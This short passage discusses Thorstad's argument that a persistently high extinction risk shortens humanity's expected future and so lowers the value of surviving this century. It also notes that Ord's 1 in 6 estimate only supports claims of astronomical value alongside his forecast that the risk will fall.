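Thorstad argues in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) that if the risk of extinction stays high, surviving this century is worth less, because the future is likely to be shorter. If the risk were 1 in 6 in every century, humanity could expect to survive only about five more centuries on average. If it were 1% per century, the average would be 99. Ord avoids this problem because he expects the risk to fall sharply if humanity survives the present period. Anyone who uses his 1 in 6 to argue that preventing extinction has astronomical value also needs his forecast that the risk will fall, which is at least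 as hard to check as the 1 in 6.
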